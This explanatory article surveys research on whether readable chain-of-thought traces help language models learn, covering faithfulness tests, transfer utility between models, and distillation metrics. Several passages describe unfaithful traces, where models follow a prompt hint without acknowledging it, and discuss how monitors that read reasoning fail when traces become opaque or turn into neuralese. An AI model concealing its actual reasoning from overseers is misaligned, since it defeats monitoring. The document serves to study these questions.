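# Are human-readable reasoning traces easier for language models to learn and generate?

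## Reasoning traces and the claim about them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it can answer straight away or first write out intermediate steps. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described it as a coherent series of intermediate steps leading to the answer. They obtained such traces by putting a few worked examples before the question. Developers now train "reasoning models" that write a trace without them.

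The usual example, which the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) also uses, is a primary-school word problem. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each. How many balls does he have now? A trace might read, "Roger started with 5 balls. Two cans of 3 balls make 6 balls. 5 + 6 = 11." The final answer, 11, comes after the trace.

That trace is readable because anyone who can add can follow it. A readable trace can still contain a wrong step, and it can also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

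### How a model writes a trace

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "5 + 6 =" a competent model puts nearly all the probability on "11". The surrounding software picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This procedure, called next-token prediction, generates both the trace and the answer.

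Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the model, and ⊕ means "append". Their analogy is a person working on a problem at a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and between resets the person can read the board and add one word. To make progress on a long problem, the person must write down partial results and use them after the next reset.

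In practice, the software saves work by keeping some internal vectors from earlier tokens, but Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in this store from the tokens themselves. One run of the model is also limited because information passes upward through a fixed number of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, stress that in the standard architecture a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token. The "6" in Roger's trace therefore helps the model as well as the reader, because the next step can start from it.

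A little notation helps to keep two things apart. Call the question x, the trace r and the answer a. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out, the model samples the trace and the answer together from one distribution, steps first. By the ordinary rules of probability,

p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) × p(a | x, r).

The first factor is how readily the model produces this trace, and the second is how strongly the trace, once written, leads to this answer. Neither factor includes readability, because readability depends on the person reading the trace as well as on the trace itself. Whether readable traces tend to have a high value for either factor is an empirical question.

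### Where traces come from

A model can come to write traces in three ways, and most current reasoning models have gone through all of them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gives high probability to the actual next token across trillions of tokens of text, most of it written by people. The result is a base model. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain that such a model's traces should be readable because using words in their human senses helps it predict human text. They call the resulting tendency a natural-language prior. Korbak and colleagues rely on the same idea but concede that nothing in the architecture enforces it. A model could in principle use tokens with meanings that people cannot decode.

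Human text is also an imperfect record of reasoning. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats web text as a compressed product of thought that usually omits the reasoning steps. A textbook, for example, includes a proof but not the author's failed attempts at it. Pretraining data therefore contains many examples of the vocabulary and habits of written argument, but far fewer full accounts of someone working through a problem.

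Supervised fine-tuning fills that gap with examples, each consisting of a question x, an expert trace z\* and a final answer y\*. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the method as training that raises log p(z\*, y\* | x), the log-probability of the expert's trace and answer given the question. In its standard form, every token of the trace is a target, so an idle remark counts as much as the decisive calculation. People can write the expert traces, but their worked solutions are expensive, so another model often writes them instead. Fine-tuning a student model on a teacher model's text is called distillation. In the usual arrangement, described in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), a very large teacher such as DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, writes the traces, and students with around 32 billion parameters learn to reproduce them. These traces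 are much longer than Roger's, and developers commonly cut them off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes does not use expert traces. The model writes its own traces, a program checks the final answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an influential version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it sampled 16 outputs for each question, then scored each output by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and 4 of the 16 outputs are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Broadly, training then makes every token in the correct outputs more likely and every token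 in the wrong ones less likely. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning, so a muddled trace with a correct answer was rewarded as much as a clear one.

Few developers publish enough to show how the three stages fit together, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuning on synthetic examples with long traces, a round of training on preferred and rejected responses, and finally reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The institute deliberately included reasoning traces in the midtraining data, and it still calls the result a base model. A recent base model may therefore give high probability to a certain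 style of trace mainly because it trained on traces in that style, rather than because it trained on human writing.

### The claim and its four versions

*13 arguments about a transition to neuralese ais*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, states the claim most directly. ("Neuralese" is reasoning in long chains of internal vectors that nobody can read.) The essay credits James Chua with the argument that natural language is a strong local optimum for models to think in. Small departures from it make things worse, though something very different may be better. Training texts put sequential reasoning into words, so a model that does the same gets a stronger training signal. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) describe a similar view, that traces should be meaningful and interpretable to people, as a "common but often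 implicit assumption". They object that it conflates two uses of a trace, as training material for a model and as an explanation for a reader.

DeepSeek started from nearly the opposite hypothesis. It skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

The claim is that, of the traces that could take a model from a question to its answer, the ones people can follow are also the ones the model learns and produces most easily. The proposed explanation is that human and machine reasoning share some structure. That explanation needs its own evidence, since models might favour readable traces only because their training text came from people, even if the two kinds of reasoning have no deeper similarity.

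The answer determines whether selecting fine-tuning traces for clarity makes a model any less capable. It also matters to people who rely on reading traces. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors that review an agent's reasoning text along with its actions, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that such monitoring can fail when traces hold the relevant information in a form nobody can easily understand.

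"Learns and produces most easily" can mean at least four things:

- (a) Readable traces are more probable under a base model. This concerns the model before any training on reasoning, and the usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a token.
- (b) Models learn readable traces from fewer examples. The measure is how much fine-tuning data a model needs to reach a fixed level of skill.
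- (c) Readable traces are better at raising accuracy after training. Here the amount of data is fixed, and the measure is the share of new questions the model then answers correctly.
- (d) Readable traces are necessary for good performance. No model does well on hard problems without them.

Versions (a), (b) and (c) are comparisons, and each can be true for one model and one kind of problem but false for another. Version (d) is much stronger, because a single model that reasons well in unreadable steps is enough to refute it. Version (a) also does not guarantee (b) or (c). If a model already gives a trace a probability close to 1, fine-tuning on that trace barely changes the weights, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

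Levy and colleagues give a simple example that distinguishes the versions. The Catalan numbers, which appear in many counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number is a sum of products of the earlier ones: the first times the last, the second times the second-last, and so on. The sixth number is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. A program that computes it one step at a time writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 along the way. A second program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, then subtracts 10 from the last number and reports 42.

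The second record is as useful to its program as the first, but a reader without the key cannot understand it. A base model would very probably assign a higher probability to the ordinary sequence, since textbooks print that one and not the shifted one. So (a) holds here and (d) fails. Versions (b) and (c) remain open, because only an experiment could show whether a language model needs more examples to learn the shifted rule or ends up less accurate with it. Levy and colleagues built the case by hand, so it shows that one version can hold while another fails, but not how often this happens in trained models.

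It is also possible for (a) to hold without (c). Suppose the trace for the tennis balls read, "Let us look at the question carefully. Roger has some balls and has bought some more." This text is readable, and a base model might well assign it a high probability. But it contains no intermediate result, so there is little reason to expect it to help with the answer.

### What a readable trace competes with

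Whether readable traces are "easier" depends on what they are compared with. Comparing a readable trace with no trace shows whether writing steps helps, but not whether the steps must be readable. A proper test changes the trace while keeping the model, the questions and the number of examples the same. Even then, differences in length can skew the results, because a longer trace gives the model more text to learn from and lets it do more computation. Studies repeatedly compare readable traces with five alternatives.

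Long, meandering text is the mildest kind of unreadability. It consists of ordinary sentences, but repetition, second thoughts and abandoned attempts make it tiring to follow. Bhambri and colleagues describe the output of models like DeepSeek-R1 as often excessively verbose, and many developers use this output for distillation.

A reasoning trace can be readable and still wrong. *Shape of Thought*, for instance, examines traces that end in an incorrect answer. If a model learns well from such traces, that is evidence against the need for correctness, but it has little bearing on whether traces need to be readable. Writers on the subject sometimes conflate the two.

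Mixed languages became a practical concern with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which sometimes combined English and Chinese in one trace. The mixing makes a trace only a little harder to follow for someone who knows both languages, but most other readers can't follow it.

Reasoning traces made of meaningless tokens are even further from readable text. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) adds reserved symbols to the model's vocabulary and starts each with a random internal vector, so the symbols initially stand for nothing. Training gives them a use inside the model, but never a meaning that a person could look up.

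In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing out its steps in tokens. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) argue for this method in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* because "language space may not always be optimal for reasoning". They say that most words in a trace only keep the text coherent, while a few critical ones require difficult planning. The LessWrong essay adds that a vector has more capacity than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, whereas the internal vector contains thousands of numbers. The main reason to doubt that this extra capacity will win out, also given in the essay, is that developers have an enormous stock of written language to pretrain on and no comparable stock of latent reasoning.

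## What makes a trace clear to a reader

Suppose a coat costs 60 euros after a 25% discount, and the question is what it cost before. A model might write, "The sale price is three quarters of the old price. One quarter is therefore 60 ÷ 3 = 20 euros, and the old price was 4 × 20 = 80 euros." Most people would call this trace clear because it has several properties, and a small change to the trace can affect one of them without affecting the others.

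Wording is readable when the reader knows the words and symbols. Someone who knows no German learns little from "Der Preis beträgt drei Viertel des alten Preises", even though the reasoning is the same as in English. "Three quarters. Twenty. Eighty." contains only everyday words and nothing false, but it leaves out the links between the steps, so the reader has to work out what the three quarters refer to and where the twenty comes from. How much a writer can leave out depends on the reader. A mathematics teacher would probably fill in the links at a glance, while a ten-year-old might not manage it at all.

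A step can also be easy to follow but hard to predict. For example, one way to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 is to write the list backwards underneath itself. Each of the 100 columns then adds up to 101, so the two lists together make 10,100 and one list makes 5,050. Anyone can check this, but few people would have thought of reversing the list.

A trace can have all of these qualities and still be wrong. "A quarter of 60 is 15, so the coat used to cost 60 + 15 = 75 euros" reads as smoothly as the correct version, and its arithmetic is right, but it takes 25% of the sale price instead of the old price. A correct final answer doesn't prove the steps correct either. If the same trace continued, "But shops like round prices, so it was probably 80", it would reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

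Faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model, so a reader can't determine it from the trace alone. If the question had included the remark "My teacher thinks it was 80", the model might have chosen 80 for that reason and then written the same explanation about three quarters, word for word. The explanation would still be clear and correct, but it would be unfaithful.

A trace written by a person isn't necessarily clear. A student might scribble "Three quarters. Twenty. Eighty." in the margin of an exam paper, while a model might write out the same reasoning in full. An experiment that compares human traces with machine traces therefore may not compare clear traces with unclear ones.

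### Clear text and the computation behind it

The teacher's remark imitates a common test of faithfulness. Researchers put a hint in the prompt and, as Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, recount, models frequently follow it without mentioning it in their traces. Du and colleagues added a way to see what the hint does to the individual steps. They cut a trace off after each step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is the change it makes to that probability:

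advantage = P(original answer, after the step) − P(original answer, before the step).

They tried this on 100 moral questions in which a community had largely agreed that a story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, contained at least one step that lastingly shifted the probability by more than 0.1. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model gave that answer 95% of the time, up from 37%, and only 15% of its traces contained such a step. The model still wrote out its reasoning when given the hint, but in most cases no single step had much effect on the outcome.

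Even where the steps do matter, their wording may not show which ones. In one trace on a geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in very similar language, that it might have made a mistake. One of these checks did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. The other uncovered a sign error in the position of a point and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked other models to pick out such steps from the text alone. The best judge without fine-tuning achieved about a ninth of the maximum score that measurement noise allowed. Fine-tuning helped, but on traces with correct answers the judges still reached only 10% to 20% of that maximum. The judges were models, so people might do better or worse. A step can also be logically necessary without changing the model's chance of reaching its answer. If the model would almost certainly have got "60 ÷ 3 = 20" right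 anyway, writing it down doesn't change that chance, even though the answer depends on it.

Text in a trace can also influence an answer even when the model's later explanation is unfaithful to that influence. The 2026 paper *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* describes inserting short pieces of artificial reasoning into the traces of three models, over 45,000 samples. The inserted hints reliably changed the answers, but the models' explanations systematically did not acknowledge this.

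### How researchers measure clarity

The simplest way to measure a trace's clarity is to ask readers. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026), participants rated from 1 to 5 how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed from them, and how confident they felt that they had understood. Bhambri and colleagues used a workload questionnaire to measure mental demand, effort and frustration, and also collected ratings of predictability, comprehensibility and faithfulness.

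Ratings of faithfulness should be interpreted cautiously because participants see only the text, not the model's computation. The same caution applies to a yes-or-no question in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) about whether the reasoning helped participants understand how the model got its answer. Participants who answer "yes" think it did, but they may be wrong.

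Using a model as the judge is cheaper than using people. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) mention one study that uses an AI judge to estimate whether a person could follow a trace, and another that uses one to look for meaningless text. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to count how often a trace abandons one approach for another. On 60 traces, the model and two human annotators largely agreed on which traces switched approaches most often, but much less on the exact counts.

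Model judges are weaker at deciding whether reasoning is sound. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested them on solutions that reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning, like the one that guesses 80 because shops like round prices. Frontier models solved the problems almost perfectly but scored as low as 48% at evaluating these solutions. People were only 6% worse at grading than at solving. The models often worked out the answer and looked for it in the solution instead of checking each step. Such a judge could easily rate an argument as clear just because its answer is correct.

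The remaining method is to give the trace to a second reader and test whether that reader can, for example, find an error in it or finish the problem.

### Transfer utility

Roytburg and colleagues built a measure of this kind, with weak language models as the second readers. A strong model, the teacher, solves a problem and writes a trace. A weak model receives the problem and the opening part of the trace, continues for up to 1,024 tokens, and gives an answer. The researchers repeat this, extending the opening by three sentences each time. If the teacher has written down the steps that matter, the weak model should start answering correctly well before it has seen the whole trace.

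Let f(W, p, x) be 1 if weak model W solves problem p after reading the first x percent of the teacher's trace, and 0 if it fails. (Where several openings fall into the same 2% band, f is their average.) The mean accuracy at position x is

μ(x) = (1/|S|) Σ_W (1/|Pₓ|) Σ_p f(W, p, x),

where S is the set of weak models and Pₓ the set of problems for which the teacher has a correct trace with a value at x. First-order transfer utility is the mean over all positions:

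FOTU = (1/|X|) Σₓ μ(x), with X = {2, 4, …, 100}.

In a simplified example with four positions, the weak models' accuracy might be 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the trace, which gives a score of 50%. Accuracies of 20%, 20%, 20% and 80% would give a score of 35%, although the complete traces are equally useful.

Twelve open models each attempted 5,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. This gave 84,396 traces. The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion.

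More accurate teachers tended to have lower transfer utility. Across the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the two was −0.39, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings and 0 no relation. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest average accuracy, 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 on transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first on transfer utility with an average accuracy of 70%. That was still among the four highest accuracies, so an accurate model can also write traces that help a weak reader.

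| Dataset | Teacher | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Transfer utility | Transfer utility without leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% | 29.9% |
| MATH | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% | 43.1% |
| GPQA | GPT-OSS-120B | 70% | 1,262 | 50.3% | 44.1% |
| GPQA | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 55% | 4,987 | 67.1% | 45.4% |
| LSAT | GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 2,544 | 44.1% | 40.6% |
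| LSAT | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 63% | 5,784 | 56.5% | 45.6% |

Kimi's traces are two to four times as long, which could explain much of its lead. Length and transfer utility have a rank correlation of +0.68. Controlling for length hardly changes the correlation between transfer utility and accuracy, which becomes −0.37, but it changes the ranking of the teachers more. When Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of transfer utility that length predicts, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the old one over all 36 combinations, but only 0.41 within MATH and 0.44 within GPQA, which is too low to be statistically significant with twelve models.

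A trace can also help a reader by giving the answer away. The researchers' detector found the correct answer in the first half of 10% to 16% of the correct traces, depending on the dataset. The last column of the table excludes openings that already contain the correct answer. With those excluded, most teachers keep roughly the same rank on MATH and the LSAT, while ranks change more on GPQA. Kimi falls to 6th on MATH, 9th on GPQA and 4th on the LSAT, and its lead over GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA shrinks from about 17 percentage points to about one. How early Kimi states its answer therefore partly explains the contrast between the two models. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B, which writes the longest traces on all three datasets, ranks first on each of them once these openings are excluded.

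The correlation of −0.39 is less certain than its reported 95% interval of −0.42 to −0.36 suggests. The interval comes from resampling traces within each model and dataset, so it does not cover the uncertainty from testing only twelve models. A limit of 8,192 tokens per output may also have lowered the accuracy of models that write at length. QwQ-32B, for instance, solved 40% of the MATH problems, less than half the rate of the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

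Transfer utility predicts whether a weak model can check a trace, at least in mathematics. Phi-3-Mini judged complete MATH traces, some of which contained inserted errors. The share of rejected traces that were actually wrong rose with the teacher's transfer utility (rank correlation 0.90). On GPQA, there was no such relation after controlling for length. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, since a weak model can redo algebra but cannot derive a scientific fact it never learned.

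None of this involved human readers, and Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that what is clear to people could differ. Repetition probably hinders a weak model much less than a person, who gets tired and loses track. DeepSeek-R1 ranks third on transfer utility, though people rated its traces the least clear in the study by Bhambri and colleagues. A weak model may also benefit from phrasing that resembles its own training text. When a Qwen model was the second reader, teachers built on Qwen models rose by an average of two places on MATH. People can often fill a gap with knowledge that a model of 1 billion parameters lacks, so an expert may be able to follow a short trace that the model can't.

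### Traces passed between reasoning models

Pal and colleagues tested stronger second readers, five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They had a separate model delete any explicit statement of the answer from one model's trace, replaced other models' traces with it, and checked how often models that received the same trace gave the same answer. On 100 MedCalc-Bench questions, which ask for a clinical value based on a patient's notes, agreement rose from 25% to 66%. On 100 examples that ask for the rule behind a few input-output pairs, it rose from 54% to 62% with traces that several models had composed together.

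The explanations transferred to other models, but so did their mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B answered 43% of the medical questions correctly with its own traces and 24% with traces from the smallest model. The smallest model answered 14% correctly with its own traces and 26% with those of GPT-OSS-20B. After one small model was trained on the medical questions with reinforcement learning, its traces increased agreement among other models from 11% to 39%, but those models' accuracy stayed at about 30%.

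Pal and colleagues tested whether people prefer traces that carry over to other models by showing medical traces from four sources to 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare. Sources that produced more agreement between models also received higher ratings, and ratings correlated more strongly with agreement than with accuracy. This is weak evidence because there are only four data points, one per source, and participants often lacked the medical knowledge to use an explanation. Participants also found the traces of GPT-OSS-20B less clear than those of DAPO-Qwen-32B, which fits with the results on transfer utility, where GPT-OSS-20B ranks only ninth for weak readers.

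Two of the four sources were joint traces. Several models generated candidates for each next sentence, and an evaluating model selected the one to which it assigned the highest probability. Participants ranked one kind of joint trace as the most understandable, but rated the other about the same as GPT-OSS-20B for clarity. Selecting high-probability sentences is evidently not enough to make a trace clear to people.

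### What people gain from seeing a trace

A reader usually wants a trace for a purpose, such as solving a problem or deciding whether to believe an answer. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 559 participants that tested whether traces help people solve problems. Each participant worked on ten LSAT-style problems with an AI system that showed its answer alone, a full trace before the answer, or a summary of the trace next to the answer.

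Participants who saw summaries did no better than those who saw only answers, although they trusted the system more and found it more pleasant to use. Full traces from a wordy open-weight model made performance worse. The full traces and summaries differed in timing as well as length, so length alone may not explain the worse performance. Participants in every condition substantially overestimated how well they had done. How pleasant they found the system explained part of this overestimation, and more of it than trust did, which fits the idea that people mistake easy-to-read text for a sign that they did well.

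The layout of the reasoning seems to matter for the second purpose, checking an answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats with 50 participants, all generated by OpenAI's GPT-5: a bare answer, an ordinary step-by-step trace, a trace chosen by majority vote among several, a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, and a general template applied to the problem. The researchers kept only the 27 problems, out of 140, on which all six formats led to the correct answer. They inserted one error into each of 42 traces and asked participants to find it.

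| Format | Chosen as favourite | Errors located | False alarms on correct traces | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.66 |
| Step by step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
| Majority vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| Subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.08 |

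Participants liked the plan-then-execution format best, but it was one of the worst for finding errors. They named subproblems as the best format for locating mistakes, yet it was the one in which they most often saw mistakes that were not there. Ordinary step-by-step traces were the best format both for finding real errors and for avoiding false ones. They were also rated easiest to understand, so that rating was a better guide to how well participants would spot errors than overall preference was. Participants did not agree much in any format about which step led most directly to the answer, with agreement between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

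The ranking of the formats is less certain than these percentages may suggest. Each participant looked for errors in only one problem per format, so each percentage for errors located or false alarms is based on fewer than 50 judgements, and a gap of 13 percentage points is a difference of only a few answers. Lim and colleagues also note that each format needed its own prompt, which may have changed the wording and level of detail as well as the structure.

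*Graphionale* (2026), a study of explanations drawn as graphs, found a similar mismatch between what people like and what helps them. On verbal problems, participants who enjoy effortful thinking were less prone to trust wrong answers when they saw a graph instead of text, but they rated the graphs as less usable, satisfying and helpful. On visual problems, the benefit disappeared, and graphs made people worse at judging when to trust the model, whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking.

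## What makes a trace easy for a model

A trace can be easy for a language model because the model already finds the text probable, or because training on it quickly makes the model better at solving problems. These two properties need different measurements, and the traces that score best on one are often not the best on the other.

### Measuring familiarity and usefulness

The basic measure of a token's familiarity to a model is its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. Suppose a trace about Roger's tennis balls begins "Two cans of 3 balls make". A person would understand the sentence whether it ended with "6" or "half a dozen". But if the model gives "6" a probability of 0.9 and "half" a probability of 0.002, their surprisals are 0.11 and 6.2, using natural logarithms.

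A token's rank is its place in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least probable. Here "6" has rank 1, and "half" might have rank 40. Rank and surprisal usually rise together, but a top-ranked token can still have fairly high surprisal. If the model spreads its probability almost evenly over ten words, the most probable word has rank 1 and a surprisal of about 2.3.

In supervised fine-tuning, the starting training loss is the untrained student's average surprisal over the tokens in the training traces. It is calculated before the first update, so it doesn't measure learning. Surprisal, rank and starting loss all come from a single pass of the untrained student over the text. None of them involves a test question, so none can show directly whether the text would help the student answer one.

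To measure usefulness, researchers have to train the student and then test it on new questions. Testing version (b) of the claim this way takes many training runs, one for each point on the curve of accuracy against number of examples, so most studies test version (c) instead.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a measure that needs test answers but no training. The student model receives part of a correct trace and continues it, and the measure is how often the student finishes correctly. This resembles transfer utility, except that the model reading the trace is the student that will later train on it.

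### Fifty-five pairs of teachers and students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared familiarity with usefulness in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* Eleven reasoning models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, served as teachers, and each wrote three traces for each of the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned five base models, the students, on each teacher's traces separately, for 55 pairings, and measured every student's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

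The table gives the results for one student, Qwen-2.5-7B, with the most familiar traces at the top. For the mean rank, any rank above 100 counts as 100.

| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy | Mean length in tokens | Mean surprisal | Mean rank | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 71.0% | 10,993 | 0.55 | 1.71 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3% | 8,798 | 0.60 | 1.84 | 48.3% |
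| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5% | 10,474 | 0.65 | 1.87 | 52.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 13,146 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 51.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 10,887 | 0.77 | 2.26 | 50.0% |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2% | 12,571 | 0.80 | 2.42 | 45.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 9,070 | 0.82 | 2.28 | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 12,078 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 47.3% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7% | 3,643 | 1.13 | 3.92 | 35.2% |
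| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 2,552 | 1.24 | 4.56 | 40.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4% | 3,823 | 1.36 | 5.19 | 42.7% |

This student did best after training on traces of intermediate familiarity. Magistral-Small's traces were the most familiar, with a mean surprisal of 0.55 (a typical token probability of about 58%), and the student reached 47.6% after training on them. It reached 52.0% with the somewhat less familiar traces of Qwen-3-8B (surprisal 0.65), and 42.7% with those of GPT-OSS-20B (surprisal 1.36, a typical probability of about 26%).

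Surprisal alone doesn't explain which traces work best, though. Traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were almost equally familiar, but the student's accuracy differed by 4.7 percentage points. Traces from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus were more familiar than those from either GPT-OSS model and gave the worst result of all.

The teacher's own skill also predicted the student's accuracy poorly, with an average rank correlation of only 0.23 across the five students. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that all nine of its teachers had answered correctly, which ruled out the possibility that some teachers had passed on more wrong answers. More accurate teachers still did not consistently produce better students. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.07 over nine teachers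 in a very different field.

The best teacher also depends on the student. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, the larger Qwen-3-14B reached 77.1%, within 0.3 points of its best result. The small Qwen-2.5-3B reached 29.6% with the same traces and 34.2% with traces from Qwen-3-8B.

Mean surprisal per token doesn't account for a trace's length, but the probability of the whole trace, p(r | x), falls with every token added. Multiplying mean length by mean surprisal gives a total surprisal of roughly 6,800 for a trace by Qwen-3-8B and 5,200 for one by GPT-OSS-20B. The GPT-OSS trace is therefore more probable as a whole, even though its surprisal per token is much higher for the student. Even for version (a) of the claim, the answer can depend on whether one measures surprisal per token or over the whole trace.

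### The rank-surprisal ratio

Yang and colleagues suggest that a student model learns little from tokens it would have generated itself, but has difficulty learning from text too unlike its own output. A good trace would then contain tokens to which the student assigns low probability but still ranks near the top of its candidates for the next token.

To capture this in a number, they began with the ratio of a token's rank rₖ to its surprisal sₖ. A plain average of these ratios is useless, because a token with a probability close to 1 has a surprisal close to 0 and its ratio becomes enormous. For Qwen-3-8B's traces the average was about 20 million. They therefore weighted each token by its surprisal, which cancels the troublesome division:

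Σ sₖ (rₖ / sₖ) / Σ sₖ = Σ rₖ / Σ sₖ.

The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace is the sum of its tokens' ranks divided by the sum of their surprisals, and lower values are better. The final version caps ranks at 100, on the grounds that tokens beyond that rank are all about equally unfamiliar to the student. In one trace by GPT-OSS-20B, the word "trick" had rank 1,414 and a surprisal of 10.69, so its ratio is 132 without the cap and 9.4 with it.

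Three invented traces of three tokens each show how the ratio behaves:

| Trace | Ranks | Probabilities | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable, but near the top of the list | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 6 | 4.61 | 1.30 |
| The same with one strange token | 1, 40, 3 | 0.5, 0.002, 0.1 | 44 | 9.21 | 4.78 |
| Wholly familiar | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3 | 0.32 | 9.49 |

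The strange token raises the ratio because rank can climb much faster than surprisal. Surprisal is a logarithm, so making a token a hundred times less probable adds only 4.6 to it, while the token's rank in this example rises from 2 to 40. The familiar trace also scores badly, because its surprisals shrink towards 0 but its ranks can't fall below 1, which makes the ratio large. Low ratios come from places where the student spreads its probability over several tokens and the teacher's token is among the most probable.

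Yang and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a simulated student that has one dominant style and one rarer style. The average token ratio was 1.30 for text in the rarer style, 1.69 for text in the dominant style and 2.23 for text unlike either, so the ratio can pick out text in a student's rarer style. Finding out whether such text is good training material would require fine-tuning.

In the real experiment, with Qwen-2.5-7B as the student, QwQ-32B's traces had the lowest ratio (2.28 / 0.82 = 2.78) and GPT-OSS-20B's had the highest (3.83). Counting a lower ratio as a better score, the ratio's rank correlation with accuracy after training averaged 0.86 across the five students, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.59 for rank alone.

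The average correlation of 0.86 depends on the cap. It drops to 0.70 with no cap or a cap of 50, and to 0.82 with a cap of 500. Yang and colleagues compared these settings on the same 55 teacher-student pairings, so 0.86 may be too optimistic for new teachers. The five students are also not independent tests, because they all learned from the same eleven teachers.

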